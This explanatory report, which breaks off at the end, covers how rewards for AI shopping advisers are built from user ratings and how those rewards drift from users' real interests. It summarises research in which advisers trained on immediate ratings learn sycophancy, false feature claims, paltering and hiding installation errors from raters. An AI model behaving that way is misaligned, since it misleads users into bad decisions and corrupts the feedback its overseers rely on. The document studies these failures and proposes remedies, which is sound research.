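# Designing rewards from user ratings for AI advisers, and how the score drifts from the user's goal

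## What an AI adviser is trained to maximise

An AI adviser is a system that recommends or informs while a person makes the decision. Examples include shopping assistants, restaurant recommenders, and a general chatbot when someone asks it which laptop to buy. Developers often refine such systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the system's answers, software turns their judgements into scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, traces its origin to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Giving good advice is one such problem, because nobody can write down a formula for it. Developers therefore ask people to judge the answers, and the system ends up maximising a score computed from what those people reported.

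How closely the score an AI adviser is trained to maximise matches the user's interests depends on ordinary design choices, such as when to ask for a rating and how many points to deduct for a bad one. A concrete example and a few terms will help explain the effects of these choices.

### A shopper who needs an 8K television

An adviser has information that the user lacks, but the user makes the decision, and the outcome comes later, often long after the conversation has ended. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore separate the interaction phase, when the user and system talk, from the acting phase, when the user acts on what they heard. They count the user's utility only over the acting phase, so a pleasant chat does not offset a bad purchase that results from it.

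A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop's adviser can read the full specification of every set in stock, but the shopper can't and has to ask. None of the sets has 8K. The adviser can say so plainly, answer vaguely by praising the picture quality, or falsely claim that one of the sets has 8K. The shopper then buys something or leaves.

The outcome scores follow Liang and colleagues, who used them for simulated shoppers:

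- no purchase scores 0;
- an unsuitable purchase scores −1;
- a suitable purchase scores up to 1, the exact figure being the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price the shopper paid.

In a different shop with two 8K sets, at $1,438 and $1,860, a shopper would score 1 for buying the cheaper set and about 0.77 for buying the more expensive one. In the example shop, nobody can score above zero, so the best an adviser can do is get the shopper to leave without buying. If an answer leads 60% of shoppers to buy a set anyway, its average score is −0.6.

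The scale is crude. A shopper who buys an unsuitable set loses one point regardless of its price, and one who buys nothing scores 0 even if a suitable set was available. But the scale gives the example an exact measure of how well the decision turned out, which a real deployment almost never has.

### True utility, rating and reward

That figure is the shopper's *true utility*, meaning how well the decision they make after the advice serves what they wanted. Two other quantities are easy to mistake for it.

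A *rating* is a person's report on the advice, such as a number of stars, a thumb up or down, or a choice between two answers. The person may be tired or polite, and may not yet know whether the advice was good. A *reward* is the single number that the training algorithm maximises. Software computes it from ratings and any other terms the designer adds, such as a penalty for each extra turn of conversation.

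The true utility, the rating and the reward can all differ for the same conversation. Suppose a customer has a friendly exchange with an adviser, buys a laptop, and gives the chat four stars out of five before discovering that the laptop lacks the one feature they asked for. The true utility is −1 and the rating is 4. If the designer maps one to five stars onto a scale from −1 to 1 and subtracts 0.1 for a follow-up question, the reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The algorithm trains only on the reward, which is positive, so it will make that sort of conversation more likely.

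Researchers call a measurable quantity that stands in for true utility a *proxy*, and a rating is a proxy at best. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same book, describes human judgements as an indirect metric for the real target and gives several reasons for caution. People's preferences shift over time, even while they label a long series of examples. How an interface displays the options affects which one people choose. And a reward model (explained below) must combine many separate considerations into a single number. The chapter also warns that in ethics "value" means a principle somebody holds, while in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward. From here on, "Q-value" has only the second sense.

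### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains behaviour through rewarded trial and error. An *agent* starts in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and lands in a new state. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings. After enough episodes, the agent learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold.

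For the television adviser, the state is the conversation so far plus the product data, and an action is the next message. The policy gives each possible message a probability. The reward may be zero until the shopper taps a star rating at the end of the conversation.

Because rewards come at different times, the agent needs a way to add them up. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a whole sequence of steps, with each later reward scaled down by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

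R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0 the agent ignores all rewards after the present step, and with γ = 1 it weights early and late rewards equally. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

In a textbook problem such as the thermostat, the reward is part of the environment, and the agent's designer takes it as given. For an adviser, somebody has to construct the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this is hard in applications where people struggle even to define success, let alone measure it.

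### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the simplest algorithms for finding a good policy, and it is small enough to run by hand. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry Q(s,a), the *Q-value*, is its current estimate of the total future reward, discounted, from taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can afterwards. To act on the table, the agent looks up its present state and picks the action with the highest entry. To improve the table, it corrects one entry after each step:

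Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it then received, and s′ is the state it reached. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for any action a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor from the return. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far Q(s,a) moves.

The first two terms in the square bracket, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), form a new estimate of the action's value that takes into account one more observed step. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the algorithm moves the entry by a fraction α of that error.

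Now for some numbers (invented, but any would do). The shopper has asked which sets have 8K, and the adviser responds by asking whether 4K might do. The table holds 0.2 for that action in that state. The shopper replies that only 8K will do and gives no feedback yet, so r = 0. In the new state the best entry is 0.8. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Then:

- the fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72;
- the error is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52;
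- the new entry is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46.

The question earned no reward itself, but its Q-value more than doubled because it led to a state from which the agent expects a good reward. If the shopper had tapped thumbs down at that moment, for a reward of −1, the fresh estimate would have been −0.28 and the new Q-value −0.04. The section on training a Q-learning adviser explains how these corrections build up over many turns.

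The update has no term for the television, so whether the set the shopper takes home has 8K resolution can affect the table only through r. If r comes from a rating given before delivery, the resolution doesn't affect the table.

More training will not fix a reward that differs from the user's goal. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values for an optimal policy if three conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. "Optimal" here means optimal for the rewards the agent receives, so an adviser that met these conditions and was rewarded with user ratings would learn to maximise those ratings.

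The proof also assumes a look-up table, and Watkins had shown that the method may fail to converge correctly with other representations. A table can hold a toy adviser with three possible answers but not a chatbot that can write any paragraph in any conversation, and developers train such chatbots differently.

### Learning a reward from people

Lambert describes the usual recipe for a language model in three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgements about its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the rating an answer would get. Then they let the first model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and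 31,000 for the last step.

Most often the judgements are comparisons: a person sees two answers and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores R(A) and R(B), then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses probabilities, it allows for people who are inconsistent or careless, but it has no separate term for people who are consistently mistaken.

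The reward model saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to rate every answer the system produces during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a further argument for it. Users often understand their own goal only implicitly, so they can't state it as a formula, but they may well recognise success when they see it. Reward modelling therefore uses the user's feedback to learn *what* to achieve, and separately uses reinforcement learning to learn *how* to achieve it. The argument depends on the paper's stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. That seems plausible for a shopper who has the television at home and switched on, but much less so for one who has just finished chatting and has no outcome to evaluate yet.

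RLHF differs from textbook reinforcement learning in a few technical ways. An episode is usually one prompt and one complete answer, though developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode. With only one answer, there is no next state to plan for, and implementations normally set γ to 1. The optimiser is typically a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the model's parameters directly to make well-rewarded answers more probable and keeps no table of Q-values, although Kaufmann and colleagues describe a variant of the general scheme built on Q-learning. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become statistically less like those of the model they started from. Lambert explains that this penalty is needed because the reward is only a proxy, which a strong optimiser can optimise too far.

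RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems, developers increasingly use the check itself as the reward. Software could easily check some of an adviser's claims too, for example by comparing a claim about resolution with the product sheet. Developers still rely on what people report to judge whether the purchase suited the shopper.

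### Goodhart's law and sycophancy

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before training, ratings may be quite a good proxy for usefulness, because most answers that people like also helped them. Training then searches for whatever raises the rating, so if some answers please people without helping them, it will tend to find those too. The earlier correlation doesn't prevent this, because it held for answers that nobody had selected for their ratings.

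This problem appeared in machine learning well before anyone trained chatbots on star ratings. Leike and colleagues mention BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, and the Inception score for generated images. Both are common measures of quality, but they produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that maximises the specified reward while departing from the intended objective. An adviser shows *drift* when the gap between its reward and its users' true utility grows during training.

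Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, and its effect varies with the situation. When a shop stocks a good 8K TV at a fair price, the shopper welcomes the honest answer, and an adviser trained on ratings has little to gain from giving any other. The problem arises when the truth is disappointing. If the shop has no 8K TV in stock, saying so leads to the best outcome available to the shopper, but they may rate the answer poorly because it is the news they least wanted.

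*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Overstating the resolution to a hopeful shopper is sycophantic. A warm tone is not, as long as the content is correct, and neither is an honest mistake that happens to please the user. The vague answer is harder to classify because every sentence in it may be true, yet a shopper who wants a yes can easily read it as one. Liang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that classify sycophancy in language models as a form of reward hacking, with human approval as the proxy. Reward hacking can also occur without sycophancy, as when an adviser cuts its answers short to avoid a penalty on extra turns.

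## Choosing what to ask users, and when

The designer of an adviser that learns from ratings has to decide who will give them, what the raters will judge, and when to ask. In the television shop, the rater could be the shopper, a paid worker who reads the transcript, or a language model that plays the shopper. They could judge one message, the whole conversation, or the television. The designer could ask for the rating when the chat ends, when the television arrives, or a year later. As far as Liang and colleagues know, companies that train shopping assistants on user feedback ask immediately, which is convenient because the shopper is still there.

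*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the feedback people can give along nine dimensions. Several matter for an adviser. Feedback can be absolute (four stars) or relative (the other shop was better). It can concern one step, a stretch of steps, a whole episode, or the agent's behaviour in general. It can evaluate what the agent did, or instruct it, as when a shopper types that the adviser should have mentioned the resolution. A typed remark carries more information than a star rating, but software has to translate it into a number and can do so wrongly.

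A thumbs down on a single message shows where the conversation went wrong. With a rating of the whole conversation, the training algorithm has to infer this, but the rating can reflect things that no single message contains, such as whether the shopper ever got a straight answer. Neither kind of rating is better in general. The evidence on when to ask is much stronger.

### A rating before the outcome is a forecast

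When the chat ends, the shopper hasn't seen the television working. They can judge the adviser's manner and speed, but to judge its advice they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, relying mostly on what the adviser told them about the television. So the adviser can raise its rating by steering the shopper to a better purchase or by making them expect one. Raising expectations is usually easier, and it is the only option if the shop has no suitable television.

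Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including the true resolution of every set, and let z be the user's state of mind at that moment. EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect from then on if the world is in state s and they act on state of mind z. Then:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

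hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the user's belief about the world, which depends on their state of mind z. P(s | w) is the prediction of a *world model*, a program that predicts what happens next from its own information w. Both formulas include z because it determines what the user does, including buying the wrong set when misled. In the foresight value, z also determines how good the purchase is expected to be, so the adviser's words can change that estimate by changing z.

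Suppose that, in the shop with no 8K sets, a vague answer leaves the shopper 80% sure the cheapest set has 8K, and they buy it. The foresight value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The hindsight value, computed with a world model that has the product sheet, is −1. If the answer is honest, the shopper leaves without buying and both values are 0. The vague answer therefore rates higher than the honest one when the rating follows the shopper's forecast, but lower when the shopper rates after delivery.

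How long does the rater have to wait? Liang and colleagues prove a bound for an idealised rater who compares two outcomes after seeing N steps of each, and who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference in score behind the rater's choice is then off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible error is 18 with no hindsight, about 6.3 with ten steps of hindsight and about 0.09 with fifty. With γ = 0.99 it is still about 120 with fifty steps, so the guarantee is of little use if the distant future matters nearly as much as the present. These figures are worst cases, though, and many outcomes settle early. For example, a buyer can see a television's resolution as soon as they switch it on.

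### Training on immediate and on hindsight ratings

The remedy is to let raters see the outcome before they rate. Using real purchases would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad outcomes is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore show raters a simulated outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

The tests used three advisory tasks: shopping in an online marketplace, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses. Each task has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. A scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features, and the adviser's data may list a feature as present, absent or unspecified.

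The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open models from Meta that are small and old by present standards. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and also served as the world model. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons from this simulated user, which talked to the advisers of two competing services, made its decisions and picked the service it preferred. What it knew when it picked depended on the condition:

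- with immediate feedback, it knew only the conversations and its own choices;
- with partial hindsight, it also learned whether the option it had chosen met its requirement;
- with oracle hindsight, it had the full set of information about the outcome.

The researchers trained advisers on these comparisons in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual approach of training the adviser against a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the adviser directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model, making the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

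With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average true utility of −0.71. Buying nothing scores 0, so the simulated shoppers would have done better on average if they had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, the same model ended with a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Training with DPO gave a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback, and 0.35 and 0.18 with partial hindsight. With immediate feedback, PPO lowered utility significantly more than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers during training and so finds more that users rate highly. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when advising on restaurants and courses.

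One of the conversations comes from the shop with two 8K sets, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third set at $1,010 whose resolution the product data did not specify. The adviser trained on immediate feedback correctly named the two 8K sets, but then recommended the $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K, and the simulated shopper bought it. The adviser trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

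The effect also spread beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B, trained only on the marketplace, was given a set of tests for made-up facts, on which higher scores are better. Training on hindsight feedback raised its average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it from 0.44 to 0.43.

### The test with 200 people

A simulated user might be easier to fool than a person, or might be fooled in different ways. Liang and colleagues therefore recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario, with an adviser trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose from a menu: ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide. The researchers had generated the adviser's replies beforehand. Participants bought something or left, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Then buyers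 learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical and very slightly favour the worse adviser, so a company that looked only at end-of-chat star ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. The other three differences are large and statistically significant. For the adviser trained on immediate feedback, there was no significant correlation between a participant's immediate rating and their true utility (p = 0.47). There was a correlation for the adviser trained on hindsight, which makes sense because people who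 hear the truth can make a fair forecast.

The experiment was much simpler than real shopping. Participants could not ask their own questions or argue with the answers. Nobody spent their own money or took a television home. The median session lasted just under five minutes, so "hindsight" was a line of text shown shortly after the decision. Each scenario had a single purchase and a requirement that was either met or not. The study is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large harm, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so in products where people have mixed aims and can check things for themselves.

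*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from a product in use. It examined thumbs up and down on conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, including conversations flagged for "disempowerment potential", broadly the risk of the assistant distorting what users believe, value or do. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Conversations with markers of distorted value judgements or actions received a lower share, which the researchers attributed to the regret that users often voice in them. The pattern fits the shopping study, but it is weaker evidence. Each thumb applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Also, if voiced regret helps to identify the conversations with these markers, their low ratings are not very surprising.

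### Why simulated outcomes can be good enough

A simulated outcome can improve a rating even though the world model also makes mistakes, and in one version of the experiment was the same small model as the adviser. This is because the adviser can bias a shopper's forecast by praising the set, but can't influence the simulation that way if the designer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The praise then can't change the simulated resolution, so training doesn't reward the adviser for exaggerating it.

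Suppose the simulator reports the wrong resolution in one case out of ten, at random. One false claim in ten then goes unpunished, and some honest answers lose points they deserved. Honest answers still score higher on average, and training depends on the average over thousands of comparisons. The experiment with the small world model fits this account. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO reached a true utility of 0.12 when it simulated its own outcomes, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

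The argument doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If a simulator always assumes that an unspecified resolution means 8K, the adviser will learn to recommend sets with unspecified resolutions, even without any deception. The simulated user must also behave like real users. Liang and colleagues tested this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The simulated user preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and comparing the simulated user with the majority leaves out the people who disagreed.

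Raters with partial hindsight can still miss bad advice, as one reported failure shows. A shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, at $950 and $770, but the adviser trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, calling it the only option that qualified. The shopper bought it and it had adjustable racks, so they would have had no complaint on learning the outcome. Their true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, and only information about the options they had not bought could have exposed the loss. The same is true when the adviser wrongly leads a shopper to buy nothing. Designers who use hindsight ratings should therefore show raters the alternatives as well as the purchase.

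### When the adviser stops tracking the truth

An adviser trained on immediate ratings may come to misjudge the products, in which case better data would help, or it may still have the right information and say something else. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested which of these happened with the marketplace advisers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

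The researchers took the cheapest item in each scenario and varied only whether the adviser's data listed the requested feature as present, absent or unspecified. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent and 20.9% of those where it was unspecified. After training on immediate satisfaction, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5%. The share of unspecified cases in which the adviser conveyed that it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

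To compare these claims with what the model had internally, they asked it a multiple-choice question about each feature and recorded the probability p that it gave to the feature being present. They then computed

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and the claim the adviser made to the customer, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An honest adviser scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims follow p in reverse. An adviser whose claims have nothing to do with p scores near 1. Training raised the index by about 0.29, and the researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the products so much as uncommitted to reporting what it had. A more complete product table would therefore help less than one might hope.

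Training also changed how answers misled shoppers. Liang and colleagues estimated that *paltering* in an answer, meaning true statements chosen to mislead, lowered shoppers' true utility by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after. The loss from unsupported claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. An automatic check of each sentence against the product sheet would catch the false claim of 8K in the television shop, but might pass the answer that praises the picture quality and omits the resolution.

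A language model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, so the distinction between paltering and similar categories is unclear. Paltering also rose much more in the marketplace where the training took place (about 58 percentage points) than in a broader test covering 100 assistant roles (about 8 points).

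### What the rater can't see

Raters may also be missing information about the present. An adviser may search several websites, compare prices and discard half of what it finds before it answers, and the user sees only the answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that when raters see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs, RLHF maximises how good the agent's behaviour *looks* given those beliefs.

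Their simplest example is an agent that installs software and leaves a log for the user. It can suppress error messages. A log with no message could then mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the failure. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed (the numbers are invented). If the user sees a silent log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the silent log looks like 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. Then:

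- an agent that shows its errors looks like 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, which is also its true value;
- an agent that hides its errors looks like 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = 2.65, and its true value is −0.5.

Training on this user's ratings would teach the agent to hide its errors. A more suspicious user, who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, rates the silent log at −6.3. With that user's ratings, hiding errors scores −0.15, which is lower than the score for showing them.

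Suspicious users create a different problem. In another of their examples, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly. A user who takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing will reward an agent that prints a long log, even though they would rather not read one. A shopping adviser might similarly give a tedious list of every website it checked. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent makes the user underestimate it less but achieves a worse true result. Hiding errors is *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes the user overestimate it more and looks better as a result. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that gets the best ratings but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't get the best ratings.

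In principle, a designer could correct for what raters can't see by knowing what each rater believes on seeing each log. Even then, feedback can't settle some questions. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no amount of feedback can show which of the two the user would prefer. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where they knew the beliefs exactly. It found the best policy in three, and they attribute one of those to luck.

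Most designers will find it easier to show raters more information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements from fully informed raters with many cheap ones, and letting raters question the system about what it did. A paid rater with the product sheet open next to the transcript could spot the false 8K claim within a minute, without waiting for a delivery or simulating one.

### What the rater believes about the adviser

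Ratings may also depend on how competent the rater thinks the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car that learns from that preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

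In one model, raters judge an action by what they expect the agent to do afterwards. Let δ be the largest gap between the value a rater assigns to an action and the value they would assign if they held the most useful beliefs about the agent. In a simple setting with noiseless preferences, the trained agent's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 1.

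To test whether beliefs change preferences, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

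This evidence is only suggestive, because the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis kept 138 of the 259 participants and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. No study in this literature has shown the same effect for advice, but if it occurs there, a rater who trusts the adviser may prefer a short, confident recommendation to one that tells the shopper to check the resolution on the maker's website. If the adviser is wrong one time in ten, the recommendation with the check is often better. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they work.

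### Who answers and who stays silent

Most users don't rate their conversations, although this report has so far assumed that they do. At Meta, only a small share of chatbot messages receive any reaction. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that the system requests from feedback that users volunteer. The designer knows how conversations were chosen for rating if the system requested the feedback. Users who volunteer feedback choose which conversations to rate, so an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably signals an especially good or bad experience. Silence may mean mild approval, or it may mean that the user gave up and left.

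If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with their conversations, and 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the designer collects 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. That is an approval rate of 44%, when the real figure is 80%. A constant bias like this would do limited harm, since it would affect every version of the adviser in roughly the same way.

The bias can change over time, because the adviser can affect who responds. Suppose a new version answers complaints so blandly that only 2% of dissatisfied users now rate it. The designer collects 16 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, and approval jumps from 44% to 80% although no user is any happier. A training algorithm that maximises the average rating would reinforce the bland answers. Designers can at least detect such a shift by requesting ratings from a random sample of conversations and recording how many users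 decline.

Hindsight ratings make non-response worse, because people have more time to drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 (37.1%) completed the second, about a year later on average, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Asking for more than a survey answer also reduces responses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the same service, but its analysis of chat histories covered only 237 of them. These people had agreed to take part in research, so an unsolicited email from a television shop would presumably get a lower response rate.

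Both studies used a Heckman correction, a standard statistical method for handling nonresponse. It models who responds, using what the researchers know about everybody, and then uses that model to adjust the estimates from those who did. It works best when something affects whether people respond but not their outcome, such as a reminder sent to a random half of them. If customers with bad purchases don't respond for reasons that nothing in the data predicts, the correction depends entirely on its statistical assumptions. A designer can plan for this by sending random reminders from the start.

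### When outcomes take months

A laptop's battery may fail after a year, and a course may or may not lead to a job, but no company will delay training until it finds out. Parts of the outcome are often available earlier. Whether the adviser described the product correctly can be checked on the day of the conversation, and returns and complaints follow within weeks. These early signals are worth collecting, although rewarding an intermediate step risks treating it as the goal itself, a problem discussed in its own section below.

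Simulation can fill in some of the rest, and is most believable where a known fact determines the outcome, as with the television. A simulator that predicts a student's career from a course description has much less information, and its errors are more likely to be systematic. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes, and leave that problem to future work.

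Real follow-up is slow and many people don't reply, but testing an adviser takes far fewer answers than training one. The gaps in the 200-person study appeared with 100 people per adviser. If 37% of customers reply after a year, as in the Character.AI survey, a designer would need to contact about 270 per adviser to hear from 100. Collecting 10,000 hindsight ratings for training would mean contacting about 27,000 customers. Assigning customers to advisers at random matters more than the exact number contacted, because people's circumstances change over a year for reasons unrelated to the advice, and random assignment spreads those changes evenly across advisers.

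The same follow-up data can also improve the reward. A designer can fit a model that predicts the later rating from what is known when the chat ends, such as the immediate rating, whether the adviser's claims matched the product sheet, and what the customer bought, and then train the adviser on the prediction. If customers who heard a false claim gave five stars in March but one star in September, the model will predict a low rating for such conversations even when the immediate rating is high. The prediction is still a proxy. It is based on conversations with the old adviser, and the new one may learn to please customers in ways those conversations don't include, so the designer needs to follow up with a new sample of customers for each version.

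## Turning ratings into a single number

Software has to convert four stars, a thumbs down or a preference for the other shop into a reward before a training algorithm can learn from it. Mapping four stars to 0.5, as in the laptop example, is one way to do this. Two designers who convert the same ratings differently can end up with advisers that give different answers.

### Raw stars and rescaled stars

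The simplest reward is the number of stars. If every conversation gets exactly one rating and nothing else affects the reward, this works as well as any other evenly spaced scale. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which answers have the highest average reward.

Adding up raw stars rewards longer conversations when the number of ratings varies. Suppose the television shop asks for stars after every message, and γ = 1. An adviser that solves the problem in one message and gets 5 stars earns 5, while one that takes four messages and gets 2 stars for each earns 8. Even a terrible rating adds to the total, so training will favour advisers that drag out the conversation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which treating human feedback as a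 reward led to "positive reward cycles", where an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the same sequence of actions.

Centring the scale on zero removes this particular incentive:

r = (stars − 3) / 2

Ratings of one to five stars become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The good adviser now earns 1 and the poor one −2. But the designer must decide which rating counts as zero, and the middle of the scale may be the wrong choice. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint of 4. With zero at 4, most of those answers would count as successes, including some the raters may have thought mediocre.

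The formula also assumes that each extra star is worth the same. An adviser that gets three stars from everyone has an average reward of 0, and so does one that gets five stars from half its customers and one star from the rest. If one star usually means an unusable television, the second adviser is probably worse. The designer could set the reward for one star to −3, but this would be a guess about what customers mean by that rating.

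### A generous rater and a strict one

People also use the same scale differently. Suppose two raters both prefer an honest answer to a vague one by one star, but the generous rater gives them 5 and 4 while the strict rater gives them 3 and 2. By chance, the generous rater sees mostly vague answers and the strict rater sees mostly honest ones.

| | Honest answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | 5 stars (1 conversation) | 4 stars (4 conversations) |
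| Strict rater | 3 stars (4 conversations) | 2 stars (1 conversation) |
| Average of raw stars | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Average after normalising | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The raw average puts the vague answer first, although neither rater does. Normalising per rater corrects this by measuring each rating against that rater's other ratings:

z = (stars − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The generous rater's mean is 4.2 and the strict rater's is 2.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.4. The generous rater's 5 becomes 2 and their 4 becomes −0.5, while the strict rater's 3 becomes 0.5 and their 2 becomes −2, so the honest answer now ranks first.

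Suppose one customer gets good advice twice and gives 5 and 4 stars, while another is misled twice, finds out, and gives 2 and 1. Normalising each customer's ratings separately turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so a misleading conversation rated two stars earns the same reward as a helpful one rated five. The formula treats the second customer's low ratings as a sign of strictness, when they were caused by bad advice. If each customer deals with only one version of the adviser, every version's normalised average is exactly zero, so a test comparing those averages can't show any difference between versions.

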